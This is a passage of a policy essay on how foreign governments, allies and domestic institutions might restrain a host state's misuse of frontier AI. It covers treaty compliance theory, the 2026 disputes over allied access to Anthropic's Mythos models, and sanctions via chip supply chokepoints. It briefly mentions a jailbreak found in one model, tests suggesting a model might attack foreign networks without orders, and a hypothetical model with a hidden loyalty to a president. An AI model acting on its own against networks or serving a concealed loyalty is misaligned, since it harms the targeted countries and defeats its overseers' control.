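Sharing information privately does little to reduce doubt about whether others will join. Suppose a testing institute sends the same alarming capability report to each of the five in confidence. Each would know about the capability but not whether the others had received the report, believed it or taken it seriously. A foreign minister may then keep quiet for fear of being the only one to complain. Publishing the report, or briefing the five ministers together, makes its contents common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that the others know them too. Each minister then has more reason to expect others to join, which could raise q from 0.2 to 0.5 and make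 joining worthwhile.

However, a government can know that others have read a report without knowing that they will act on it. Common knowledge can even lower q. In June 2026, European governments were publicly joining the American-led Pax Silica despite the limits on their access to frontier models. A government considering a protest could reasonably have concluded that few others would join it.

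Common knowledge can reduce free-riding if it includes who has promised to act. Suppose three of the five governments announce a joint campaign and the other two stay out. Each of the three knows that if it leaves, the pressure fails and it loses 10 to save 3, so it has good reason to stay. A campaign of all five would be less stable, because any one of them could leave without affecting the result. But with a campaign of three, governments would argue about who should be in the group, since the two that stayed out would gain 10 each and the three that acted would keep only 7. In a real dispute, they also would not know how many governments were enough, which would bring back some of the doubt.

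The example also gives every government the same stake. A government that would gain less than 8 from success would never join on this reasoning, because its chance of deciding the result is at most 0.375. Many countries may be in this position when the threat is a power grab inside the United States, which would affect them only indirectly. A government that would gain 20 because it was the host's next likely target would have just enough reason to join even at q = 0.2.

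In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) think that scholars have overestimated free-riding. They write about treaties and assume that most states will keep complying even when others cheat. Using an argument by the economist Mancur Olson, they note that one state or a small group will provide a shared benefit alone if it gains enough from doing so. In the cases they describe, the United States often played this role. For example, after years of fruitless appeals, Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. But with frontier AI, the United States is one of the two host states, and the country most able to act alone against it is China, the other host.

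### Dialogue or punishment

The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes doubt that governments usually decide whether to keep their commitments by comparing gains with penalties. Officials do not have time to recalculate every decision, so they tend to follow existing rules, and an official who proposes breaking one openly has to persuade colleagues. States also help write the treaties they join, so the terms are more likely to suit them. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can use statistics to prove that states tend to comply, and they adopt this as a working assumption, just as their opponents assume that states break rules whenever they gain from it.

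Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty violations are not deliberate. The treaty may be unclear, the government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or the necessary changes may take years. They consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use against such problems. They prefer transparency, technical help, better ways of settling disputes, and "jawboning", which means persistent argument with the suspected violator. The suspect has to explain itself, other governments examine each excuse, and eventually it must either conform or openly defy a rule that it accepted.

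Their main example is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against ballistic missiles and allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. After years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty remained in force throughout. But the United States had linked the issue to progress on future arms agreements, so keeping the radar also put those agreements at risk.

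Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but think the record is misleading, because states may mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals. A school board member decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They expect deep treaties to need stronger punishment, because cheating on them brings a larger gain.

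They illustrate this with a model of two countries whose tariffs start at 100%. Each gains from a mutual cut but gains more by cheating while the other complies. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment, but even endless punishment cannot support a cut deeper than about 37%. Applied to AI, the model suggests that if other countries expect to be able to punish a host for only a couple of periods, they can hold it only to a shallow commitment. A promise never to use a large AI advantage against anyone would be a very deep commitment.

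Downs and his colleagues also show why detection can be useless without a response. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, the Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding even when officials knew or suspected that Japan was cheating. In the model's terms, d was too low and r was also low. They cite a 1961 article on this problem by the strategist Fred Iklé, "After Detection—What?"

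Both sides cite the same success against oil pollution as evidence. From 1954, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. Few captains obeyed, and inspectors could not see what happened on the open ocean. In 1978 governments required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port authorities could easily check whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and his colleagues agree that this was essential, but point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine.

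The tanker case probably depended on both easy inspection and a real penalty. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the port, because a model built for an American intelligence agency can stay on American servers, outside other countries' control. Foreign governments can inspect only what the host shows them, and they need another way to impose a penalty.

Chayes and Chayes do have a good argument for why discovery alone sometimes deters. In a passage that Downs and his colleagues quote, they write that likely discovery "reduces the expected benefits rather than increasing the costs". The simple model leaves this out because it keeps B fixed. Suppose the host plans to hide malicious software in another country's power grid, and discovery would destroy three-quarters of its value because the target would remove it. With a 90% chance of discovery, the average gain falls from 40 to 13. Even if others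 are only 20% likely to respond, the expected penalty is 18, so the host now holds back. This effect applies only to misuse that depends on secrecy. A host that openly withholds its best models, or openly threatens a smaller country, loses none of its gain when others find out.

A larger problem with jawboning, their preferred method, is that it relies on a rule the accused government has accepted. American negotiators could point to a treaty sentence about where radars belonged. No treaty written for frontier AI requires the United States or China to share its best models or limits how its intelligence agencies use them. Older commitments cover some cases. Patell and Guest note that the United States promised in the UN Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty, which would help a victim of coercion argue its case. It would help much less in a dispute about withheld access, where the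 host could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was preventing cyberattacks.

Secrecy also makes it harder to demand explanations. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the 1972 treaty. A legal unit in the Pentagon checked each test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the programme complied. The rules were classified, so Soviet lawyers had not seen them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted such an assurance from Moscow. An American agency today could follow strict internal limits on AI and be just as unable to convince foreigners that it was doing so.

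The dialogue approach suits accidents and misunderstandings better. If an American model attacks a foreign network without orders, as AISI's tests suggest might happen, both governments have an interest in finding out why. Talking is also easy enough to try first when a host limits access for reasons that may be honest. The enforcement argument fits deliberate coercion or a planned seizure of power better, because the host knows what it is doing and expects to gain a great deal.

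Enforcement also rests on demanding assumptions. Somebody must be willing to punish, the punishment must at least offset the host's gains, and the parties must expect to deal with each other for long enough. The waiting problem makes the first assumption doubtful, and advanced AI could undermine the other two. Downs and his colleagues acknowledge that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but add that policymakers know far less about how to bring such changes about.

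### Informing people inside the host state

Victims of misuse could respond to it, as could foreign governments. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) distinguishes the ability to detect a violation from the ability to respond to it. Relying on victims to report violations often takes less effort than constant monitoring, but it works only if they can tell what has happened to them. A foreign company that loses access to a model can report it immediately, while someone whom an agency secretly profiles with AI may never find out. Dai also asks whether the victims' government shares their interests. A government that receives valuable intelligence from the United States may prefer not to complain about American surveillance of its own citizens.

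*Why Comply?* (Dai 2005) presents a mathematical model in which a government's decision to keep a commitment depends on how much electoral influence different domestic groups have and how well informed they are. Information can therefore change the decision without any foreign sanction, if it reaches a group whose votes the government needs. This is the strongest argument for having a foreign testing institute that publishes its findings, particularly when the host's own institute has stopped doing so.

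Informed groups may also want the government to continue. Dai's *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006) allows for groups with competing interests, so elections can help or hurt compliance. The political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) describes a similar objection by Stephen Chaudoin, that some people would lose if their government complied. In the United States, these could include defence contractors and voters who enjoy their country's lead in AI. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Voters have a stronger reason to object to AI surveillance of themselves.

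If domestic groups object, foreign knowledge can matter even when foreign governments are unlikely to respond. The host in the earlier example faces only a 20% chance of a foreign response. Suppose that publishing the same information also creates a 40% chance that Congress, the courts or voters respond, independently of foreign governments, and that either response would impose a penalty of 100. The chance of at least one response is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.6), or 52%. With a 90% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is about 47, more than the gain of 40. These probabilities are invented, like the earlier ones, and statistical studies of public shaming have found mixed effects.

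A domestic response comes sooner than most foreign penalties, since an American court can block a programme within days and Congress can refuse to fund it. China's government faces no competitive national elections and controls its courts, so foreign reports would probably add little to the chance of a domestic response there. An American leader who used AI to escape courts and elections would weaken the same protections, so foreign reports would have to reach courts and voters while they could still act.

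## Diplomatic pressure and withheld cooperation by allies

Allies can pressure a host state in ways that its own voters and courts cannot. The United States stations troops in Japan, Germany and Britain, receives intelligence from close partners, and has companies that sell software to governments across Europe. An ally that learned the host state was misusing AI could interfere with any of these arrangements, or hint in private that it might. Nearly all the evidence concerns the United States, because China's only formal military ally is North Korea.

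### From a private complaint to a refusal

The mildest form of pressure is a private protest, in which an ambassador tells a senior official what her government has learned and asks the host to stop. The ally risks little, and the host can change course without appearing to back down. A protest works best when the host did not expect it, or when some of the host's own officials dislike the policy and can cite the complaint in internal arguments. It changes little if the host expected it and went ahead anyway. Because other allies do not learn of a private protest, it does not assure them that someone else will act.

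An ally can also link its complaint to something else the host wants, such as a trade agreement. American negotiators did this in the 1980s when they tied progress on arms agreements to the Krasnoyarsk radar. Linkage gives the host a reason to care about a complaint it would otherwise ignore. But one of the ally's ministries then has to hold up an agreement that another may have spent years negotiating, and the host can link issues too.

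The strongest step is to refuse something the host needs. How much that hurts depends on how easily the host can replace it:

cost to the host = value of the ally's help − value of the best replacement

Suppose an ally's intelligence on some region is worth 10 to the host, and the host's own drones and satellites could supply information worth 8. If the ally withholds its intelligence, the host loses only 2. Suppose also that the host would retaliate by withholding help worth 15 to the ally, and that the ally's refusal has a one-in-ten chance of ending the misuse. Refusing would then be worthwhile only if the ally valued ending the misuse at more than 150. These numbers are invented, but a host much stronger than its ally will usually have the advantage in this calculation.

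Several allies refusing together can leave the host state without replacements for their help. If a military operation needs two of five foreign airfields, the host can lose three but not four. The first ally to refuse therefore risks retaliation while achieving nothing by itself. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. American commanders had to change their plan, but the invasion began later that month, mostly from Kuwait.

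| What an ally could refuse | What the host would lose | Why the host might cope |
|---|---|---|
| Bases and airspace | Reach for its aircraft, ships and listening stations | Other allies have bases, and an AI programme can run on servers at home |
| Intelligence | Coverage of places it watches less closely | It collects far more itself, and could cut off the ally in return |
| Votes | Support in the United Nations and similar bodies | Both host states can veto binding Security Council resolutions |
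| Contracts | Revenue for its AI companies, which may then lobby their own government | The ally's agencies lose the service and may find no equal supplier |
| Testing and research | Independent findings about dangerous models | The ally would give up its own view of those models |

Capability reports are of limited help to allies deciding what cooperation to withhold. A report that an American model is good at picking out faces in video might worry a British minister, but she would need information about how the model was used to know whether British intelligence was supplying material to a programme that misused the model. If she knew, she could stop supplying that material. Otherwise she could only cut off a large part of the relationship on suspicion or leave all of it in place.

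### The June order against foreign users

Britain was the best-informed ally going into the access disputes of 2026. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

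Other allies were gaining access by June. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including energy, water and health providers, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Anthropic had also offered access to the European Union after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost this access within days, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House.

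On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to a researcher at Amazon who found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months.

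Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the following weekend seeking an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". According to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), an administration official told the New York Post that the ban was meant to protect American technology, so exempting another country would be "completely illogical". The same official sources said the White House was working directly with Anthropic on a way forward. Human Events is a partisan conservative outlet, but its account of the refusal agrees with The Telegraph's.

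At the G7 summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, European leaders argued that America would benefit from sharing its AI models. President Macron said that nobody would buy American AI that Washington might shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, raised the same concern. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen appealed to a "mutual interest" in sharing technology. Diplomatic sources quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) said that a group of trusted partners would help keep China from catching up.

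None of these leaders publicly threatened to withhold anything. The Europeans planned to avoid discussing Trump's feud with Anthropic and to ask for trusted status instead. They also had reason to be careful about starting a contest in which each side used unrelated issues as leverage, since Human Events was reporting that Trump had told Macron to end France's digital services tax or face a 100% tariff on French wine.

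The summit produced no access agreement. Several delegations raised the trusted-partner idea with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the leaders asked financial officials and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier AI. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, and Mark Carney's government in Canada supported the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that nothing binding followed.

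On 26 June the Commerce Department partly lifted the restriction. In a letter that Reddie quotes, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. All the approved organisations were American. The permission also covered their foreign employees, so a British engineer at an approved American company could use the model before the British government could.

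The department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Anthropic said the decision followed new safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The company also gave designated parts of the US government expanded early access to both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but foreign organisations that had used Mythos 5 had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed widening access.

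The public record therefore suggests that access returned mainly because of technical fixes and a bargain with the company, though the allies may still have had some influence. Macron's point about lost sales also served the companies' interests, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. More than 120 specialists had written to the Commerce Department to oppose the order. Nobody outside the administration can say how much each factor mattered, but the sequence in which access returned is consistent with the government putting its own agencies and companies first.

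### The September hold on British testing

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. AISI did not receive it, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. However, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

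Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official said the aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. He justified the request "because they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Companies had found the administration's rules hard to follow. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about the programme that gives trusted companies early access.

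Britain's public reply was mild. Officials played down the effect and said the two countries were working closely together, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The government said in a statement about the risks from AI that "no country can tackle them alone". Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer, had been in New York that week presenting Britain as an honest broker on AI and proposing a single set of global principles. Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme".

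The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would again test models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the change. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

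The US reversal on Britain's testing of AI models is the best evidence from 2026 that an ally's quiet lobbying can change a host's decision about frontier AI, but that evidence comes from the government that did the lobbying and a newspaper it may have briefed. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. It also offers another possible explanation, that the administration was becoming less hostile to safety measures. Two days before The Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. Washington may also have given up less than "reversal" suggests, because the original request was only for a delay until American officials had finished their review.

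In early December 2026 British access appeared to be working, at least with OpenAI. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its November release, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute planned to run the same exercise on other companies' models. Narayan said in October that AISI was also testing Google's Gemini, which Google had restricted to vetted security experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. AISI still has no legal right to access any of these models. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

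### Why access is an imperfect test

Both disputes were about access to models, and nobody showed that Washington was misusing them. Washington's stated purpose in June was to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, but the allies could not tell whether that was its only motive.

Washington gained little from keeping AISI away from a model for a few more weeks, so minor diplomatic consequences or a few calls to the right officials might have been enough to change its mind. A president who was using AI to spy on political opponents would have much more to lose by stopping, so the same lobbying would probably fail.

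However, the allies used very little of their leverage. They wanted a favour restored, they had reason to hope the restriction was temporary, and a public threat might have made things worse. Governments might do more if they had evidence that an American agency was attacking their power grids. So the June refusal shows that requests and appeals to mutual interest can fail, but it is poor evidence about what would happen if several allies closed their bases or stopped sharing intelligence.

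The disputes also did not depend on capability reports, because users notice at once when they lose access to a model. Britain had AISI's first-hand knowledge of an earlier Mythos model, but in June it received no better treatment than other allies. American officials may even have had an easier time defending a ban on a model that a respected British institute had found to be good at breaking into networks.

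AISI's skill could have helped in October. America's testing centre has a much smaller budget than AISI, so Washington might value a second opinion. The AI companies also have reasons to want one, because security experts widely cite AISI's findings. But a government has this kind of influence only while it remains useful to the host.

The host can discourage complaints by threatening to withdraw access to its models. Suppose AISI found that an American model had a hidden loyalty to the president, and Britain protested publicly. The administration could ask developers to stop sending models to AISI, as it did in September, and Britain would lose its best means of following what happened next. British ministers would have to weigh this risk before every protest. An ally with regular access therefore knows more, but may be more reluctant to act on what it knows. Britain's muted statement in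 September is consistent with such caution, although the government may have thought that private talks would work better.

### Taiwan's reactor and the Caribbean boats

Two cases outside AI involved something closer to misuse. In the first, the government that learned the secret was much stronger than the one keeping it.

Taiwan began working towards nuclear weapons after China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States discovered some of this work in the 1970s and extracted promises to stop, but Taiwanese scientists later resumed parts of it in secret. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, had been passing information to the CIA for several years when he left for the United States in January 1988. American officials then demanded that Taiwan give up the weapons work and shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium. Lee Teng-hui,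 who had become president that month, agreed.

Taiwan had little choice because it relied on American weapons for its defence against China and American fuel for its nuclear power stations, and it had no comparable protector to turn to. Washington had held most of this leverage throughout the 1980s but lacked proof strong enough to make denial pointless, which Chang's defection helped to supply. That knowledge mattered a great deal because the United States already had the power to act on it.

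Several other things made the pressure effective. Taiwan had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so American officials could point to a promise it had made. A new president could abandon his predecessor's project without much embarrassment. Once the reactor had stopped, inspectors could check that it stayed off. By contrast, an American intelligence agency that promised to stop misusing a model could run the same model in another data centre, and American allies might never know.

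Britain was the weaker party in the second case. In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs. Britain has territories in the region and had long helped the US Coast Guard find suspected smugglers so that it could stop and arrest them. CNN reported on 11 November that Britain had quietly stopped sharing this intelligence about a month earlier, because British officials believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to take part. The British government did not comment on intelligence matters. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the story false and said that nothing had impeded the operations.

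The strikes continued. They had killed about 75 people when CNN published its story, and the total passed 100 before the end of December, shortly before the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. As in the earlier example, the ally's help was useful, but the best replacement was almost as good, because the United States had its own drones, surveillance aircraft and warships in the region.

The pause kept British officials from contributing to attacks they thought unlawful, which was probably its main purpose. It may also have given critics in Congress another argument, and the strikes might have been more frequent with British help, though there is no way to measure this. If Rubio was right that CNN's story was false, the case shows nothing about British pressure. Otherwise, it is an example of an ally withholding something useful over a grave accusation without stopping the conduct.

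British officials could learn about the strikes from the administration's own announcements and videos. An ally would know less about an AI programme. Britain could stop sharing information about boats because it knew which information helped the navy to find them. If an agency trained a model on thousands of data streams from many partners, each partner might be unable to tell whether its data had been used against anyone.

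In both cases the outcome depended on whether the state needed its ally. Taiwan relied on American protection, so the United States was able to end the programme once it knew about it. The American strikes in the Caribbean continued after Britain learned of them, because the United States could manage without British help there. Most foreign governments that learn of misuse by an American or Chinese government would have as little leverage as Britain, or less.

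Advanced AI will probably deepen this dependence. Clubic lists organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among those that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical systems. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Such attacks give governments more reason to want the best American defensive tools, which makes them less willing to risk losing those tools by complaining. Partly for this reason, some European governments are seeking independent supplies of AI.

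### Whether America needs its allies against China

A common reply is that the United States needs its allies to compete with China. American officials make part of this argument. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The State Department said that no nation could secure them alone, as quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). If American officials believe this, they should be unwilling to drive their partners away.

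The declaration's wording might even help an ally. Its signatories call for coordinated action against "economic coercion", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A small country could cite this if Washington threatened to cut off its access to American AI models unless it made some concession. But the United States wrote the agreement with rivals in mind, and other signatories would have to be willing to say publicly that it also applied to America.

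Several European governments joined Pax Silica in June despite the limits on their access, and Britain signed the declaration in November, only a month after regaining its testing rights. Britain may have signed because the dispute was over, or because it had agreed to sign in return for those rights. There is no public sign that any signatory asked for guaranteed access or for a limit on how the United States would use its models. An ally has more influence before it signs an agreement than afterwards, and these governments appear not to have used theirs.

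Fear of China also weakens the allies' threats. The countries the United States most needs against China are often the ones that would find it hardest to leave the alliance. Japan, South Korea and Australia depend on American protection, and China is much closer to them than to the United States. If Japan closed an American base in protest at some misuse of AI, it would weaken its own defence. American officials know this, so they would probably doubt a Japanese threat to close one.

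Competition with China also does not always make Washington more willing to share models with allies. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services, including China's, would misuse American models, and each additional foreign user is another way a model or its methods might leak. At the G7, European diplomats argued that sharing models with them would help contain China, while the Trump administration was using the same rivalry to justify keeping the models at home.

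Washington can also deal with Beijing directly. Before a Trump-Xi meeting planned for November in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would discuss ways to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. VOA reported that an emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet operating. If the two host states can address some shared risks between themselves, each needs other countries' help somewhat less.

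American politicians could take the allies' side. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said in November that the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She expects the administration's position might shift now that Democrats have a majority in Congress, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, which reposts an interview from an Australian newspaper.

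Allied pressure is therefore most likely to work on modest requests, such as restoring AISI's access, where refusing would annoy a useful partner and gain Washington little. It is less likely to work when the misuse is part of the contest with China. An administration that breaks into foreign networks or keeps its best models secret to stay ahead of Beijing would be pursuing the same goal that makes it want allies, so it could accept some damage to its alliances. Allies would have a better chance if they controlled something that the United States needed for its AI lead and could not get elsewhere. A few of them do, because they make the chips and the machines that produce them.

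## Sanctions and control over chip supplies

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments impose to make another government change its behaviour. They are the usual step between protest and force. The most damaging sanction against a state that hosts frontier AI would probably be refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could each attempt this, but all four depend on the United States.

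### What sanctions need from information

Sanctions work badly if other countries keep trading with the target, so a government that wants those countries to join has to prove its accusation to them. It also has to name the act it objects to and say what would end the sanctions.

The European Union met these conditions in a dispute over steel. In 2002 President George W. Bush placed tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them in November 2003, and the EU prepared duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, including oranges from Florida, a state that mattered to Bush's re-election. He withdrew the tariffs in December, before the duties took effect. The EU's evidence was a ruling from a body the United States had joined, and anyone could see whether the tariffs were still in force.

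A capability report would give a coalition much weaker grounds to act, since the fact that a company has a powerful model does not show that its government has done anything wrong. Information about how the host state uses a model could identify a specific act, but a foreign government that got it from a spy may refuse to share it with partners. Withheld access is much easier to prove. The American order of June 2026 and its removal were both public immediately.

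Secret misuse also makes it hard to know when to end sanctions. Suppose a coalition demanded that an American agency stop using a model to attack foreign networks. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and that a state might delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it. The coalition would have to lift its sanctions without proof or keep them indefinitely, and a target that expects permanent sanctions has little reason to comply. UN sanctions on Iraq had this problem in 1997, when US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that they should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

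Better information may help most before sanctions begin. *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, from the University of Amsterdam, reports that threats work better the more they would cost the target, and that they become more effective relative to imposed sanctions when there is less uncertainty. The study measures uncertainty through networks of formal alliances, so its result is about how well governments know each other in general. It does not test whether one disclosure about an AI model would have the same effect.

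### How often sanctions work

By the best-known estimate, sanctions succeed about a third of the time. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott collected episodes since 1914 in which governments used sanctions for foreign policy goals. They scored each episode on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, and counted those above a cutoff as successes. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer extends the count to 2014 and finds 76 successes in 224 episodes. He calls the standard tolerant because a government that achieved only part of its aim can pass.

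Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted five. Of the other 35, he concluded that direct or indirect force had settled 18, and he found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were too unclear to judge. Pape also separates sanctions from trade wars, so he would call a US threat against China over human rights a sanction, but the same threat over copyright a trade war.

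Some scholars suspected that both counts missed the governments that gave in early. In *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) searched news archives and listed 1,412 cases, including 567 in which a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. When they counted negotiated settlements as successes, they found 576 successes, 262 of them at the threat stage.

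| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer | 224 | Aims partly met, with a substantial contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 | A political concession that sanctions won without force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,024 with known outcomes | Target gives in wholly or partly | 37.5% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | All 1,412 | The same, with unknown and ongoing cases as failures | 27% |
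| Morgan and colleagues, relaxed | 1,024 with known outcomes | Target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 56% |

The success rates differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Pape counted a success only when sanctions won a political dispute by themselves, while Hufbauer and his co-authors also gave credit when sanctions helped. Nearly half of the cases listed by Morgan and colleagues were purely trade disputes, which Pape leaves out. Including threats also changes the mix of cases. Governments that mind sanctions most tend to give in when threatened, so those actually sanctioned are often the stubborn ones.

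In Hufbauer's data for 1970 to 2014, sanctions succeeded in 16 of 35 episodes where the sender wanted a modest policy change, 22 of 73 aimed at regime change or democracy, and none of the 10 meant to disrupt a military adventure. Restoring a foreign customer's access to a model resembles the modest cases. Stopping a president who uses AI to escape elections is closer to the democracy cases, and stopping attacks on another country's power grid is closest to the military ones. Ten episodes are too few for a reliable rate, but sanctions are probably least likely to work against the most serious misuse.

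Some of Hufbauer's other results favour allies who want to restrain the United States. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases when relations had been cordial and 18% when they had been antagonistic. They succeeded in 47% of cases against democracies and 27% against autocracies, so China would be the harder target on both measures. However, most targets were much smaller than the governments that sanctioned them. Morgan and colleagues record the United States as the most frequent target, with 103 cases, but many of these may have been trade disputes like the one over steel. There is little evidence about small countries imposing sanctions on a superpower over national security.

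Sanctions may also damage an economy without changing its government's policy. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, reviewed 1,547 cases up to 2023 and found that sanctions usually hurt the target's economy badly, but that targets often adapt or trade with someone else. By early 2023, China and India were buying close to 75% of Russia's crude oil exports, up from 26% in 2021. Replacing lost AI chips would be much harder for a host state than finding new oil buyers was for Russia.

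### Who could cut off the chips

American companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest parts of the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. It then packages the chips with high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. Japanese companies provide silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and much of the equipment. Several of these supplies are chokepoints, meaning that few states control them and a sanctioned state cannot quickly replace them. Barnett observes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

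The times in the table are rough judgements, because companies rarely publish how much stock they hold.

| Supply | Who could stop it | How soon it would hurt | What Washington could use in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports | A year or more for new machines, perhaps months if ASML also stopped repairs | Light sources that ASML makes in California |
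| Chip fabrication | Taiwan's government | Days or weeks | American tools and design software, and military support against China |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea's government, through SK Hynix and Samsung | Weeks or months, as stocks ran out | American tools, rival memory from Micron, and military protection |
| Materials and tools | Japan's government | Months for chemicals, longer for tools | Licences for Nvidia chips, tariffs and military protection |

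Dutch restrictions would take effect most slowly, because installed machines keep working and those that print AI chips are mostly in Taiwan. If ASML refused to sell to factories in the United States, Nvidia's supply would barely change for years. The Dutch would have to stop sales to TSMC too, which would harm Taiwan over Washington's actions. Taiwan itself could act within days by stopping finished chips at the airport, but it relies on American weapons for its defence and is the least likely of the four to try. TSMC has also moved some production to Arizona, where it began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, although it still sent them to Taiwan for packaging.

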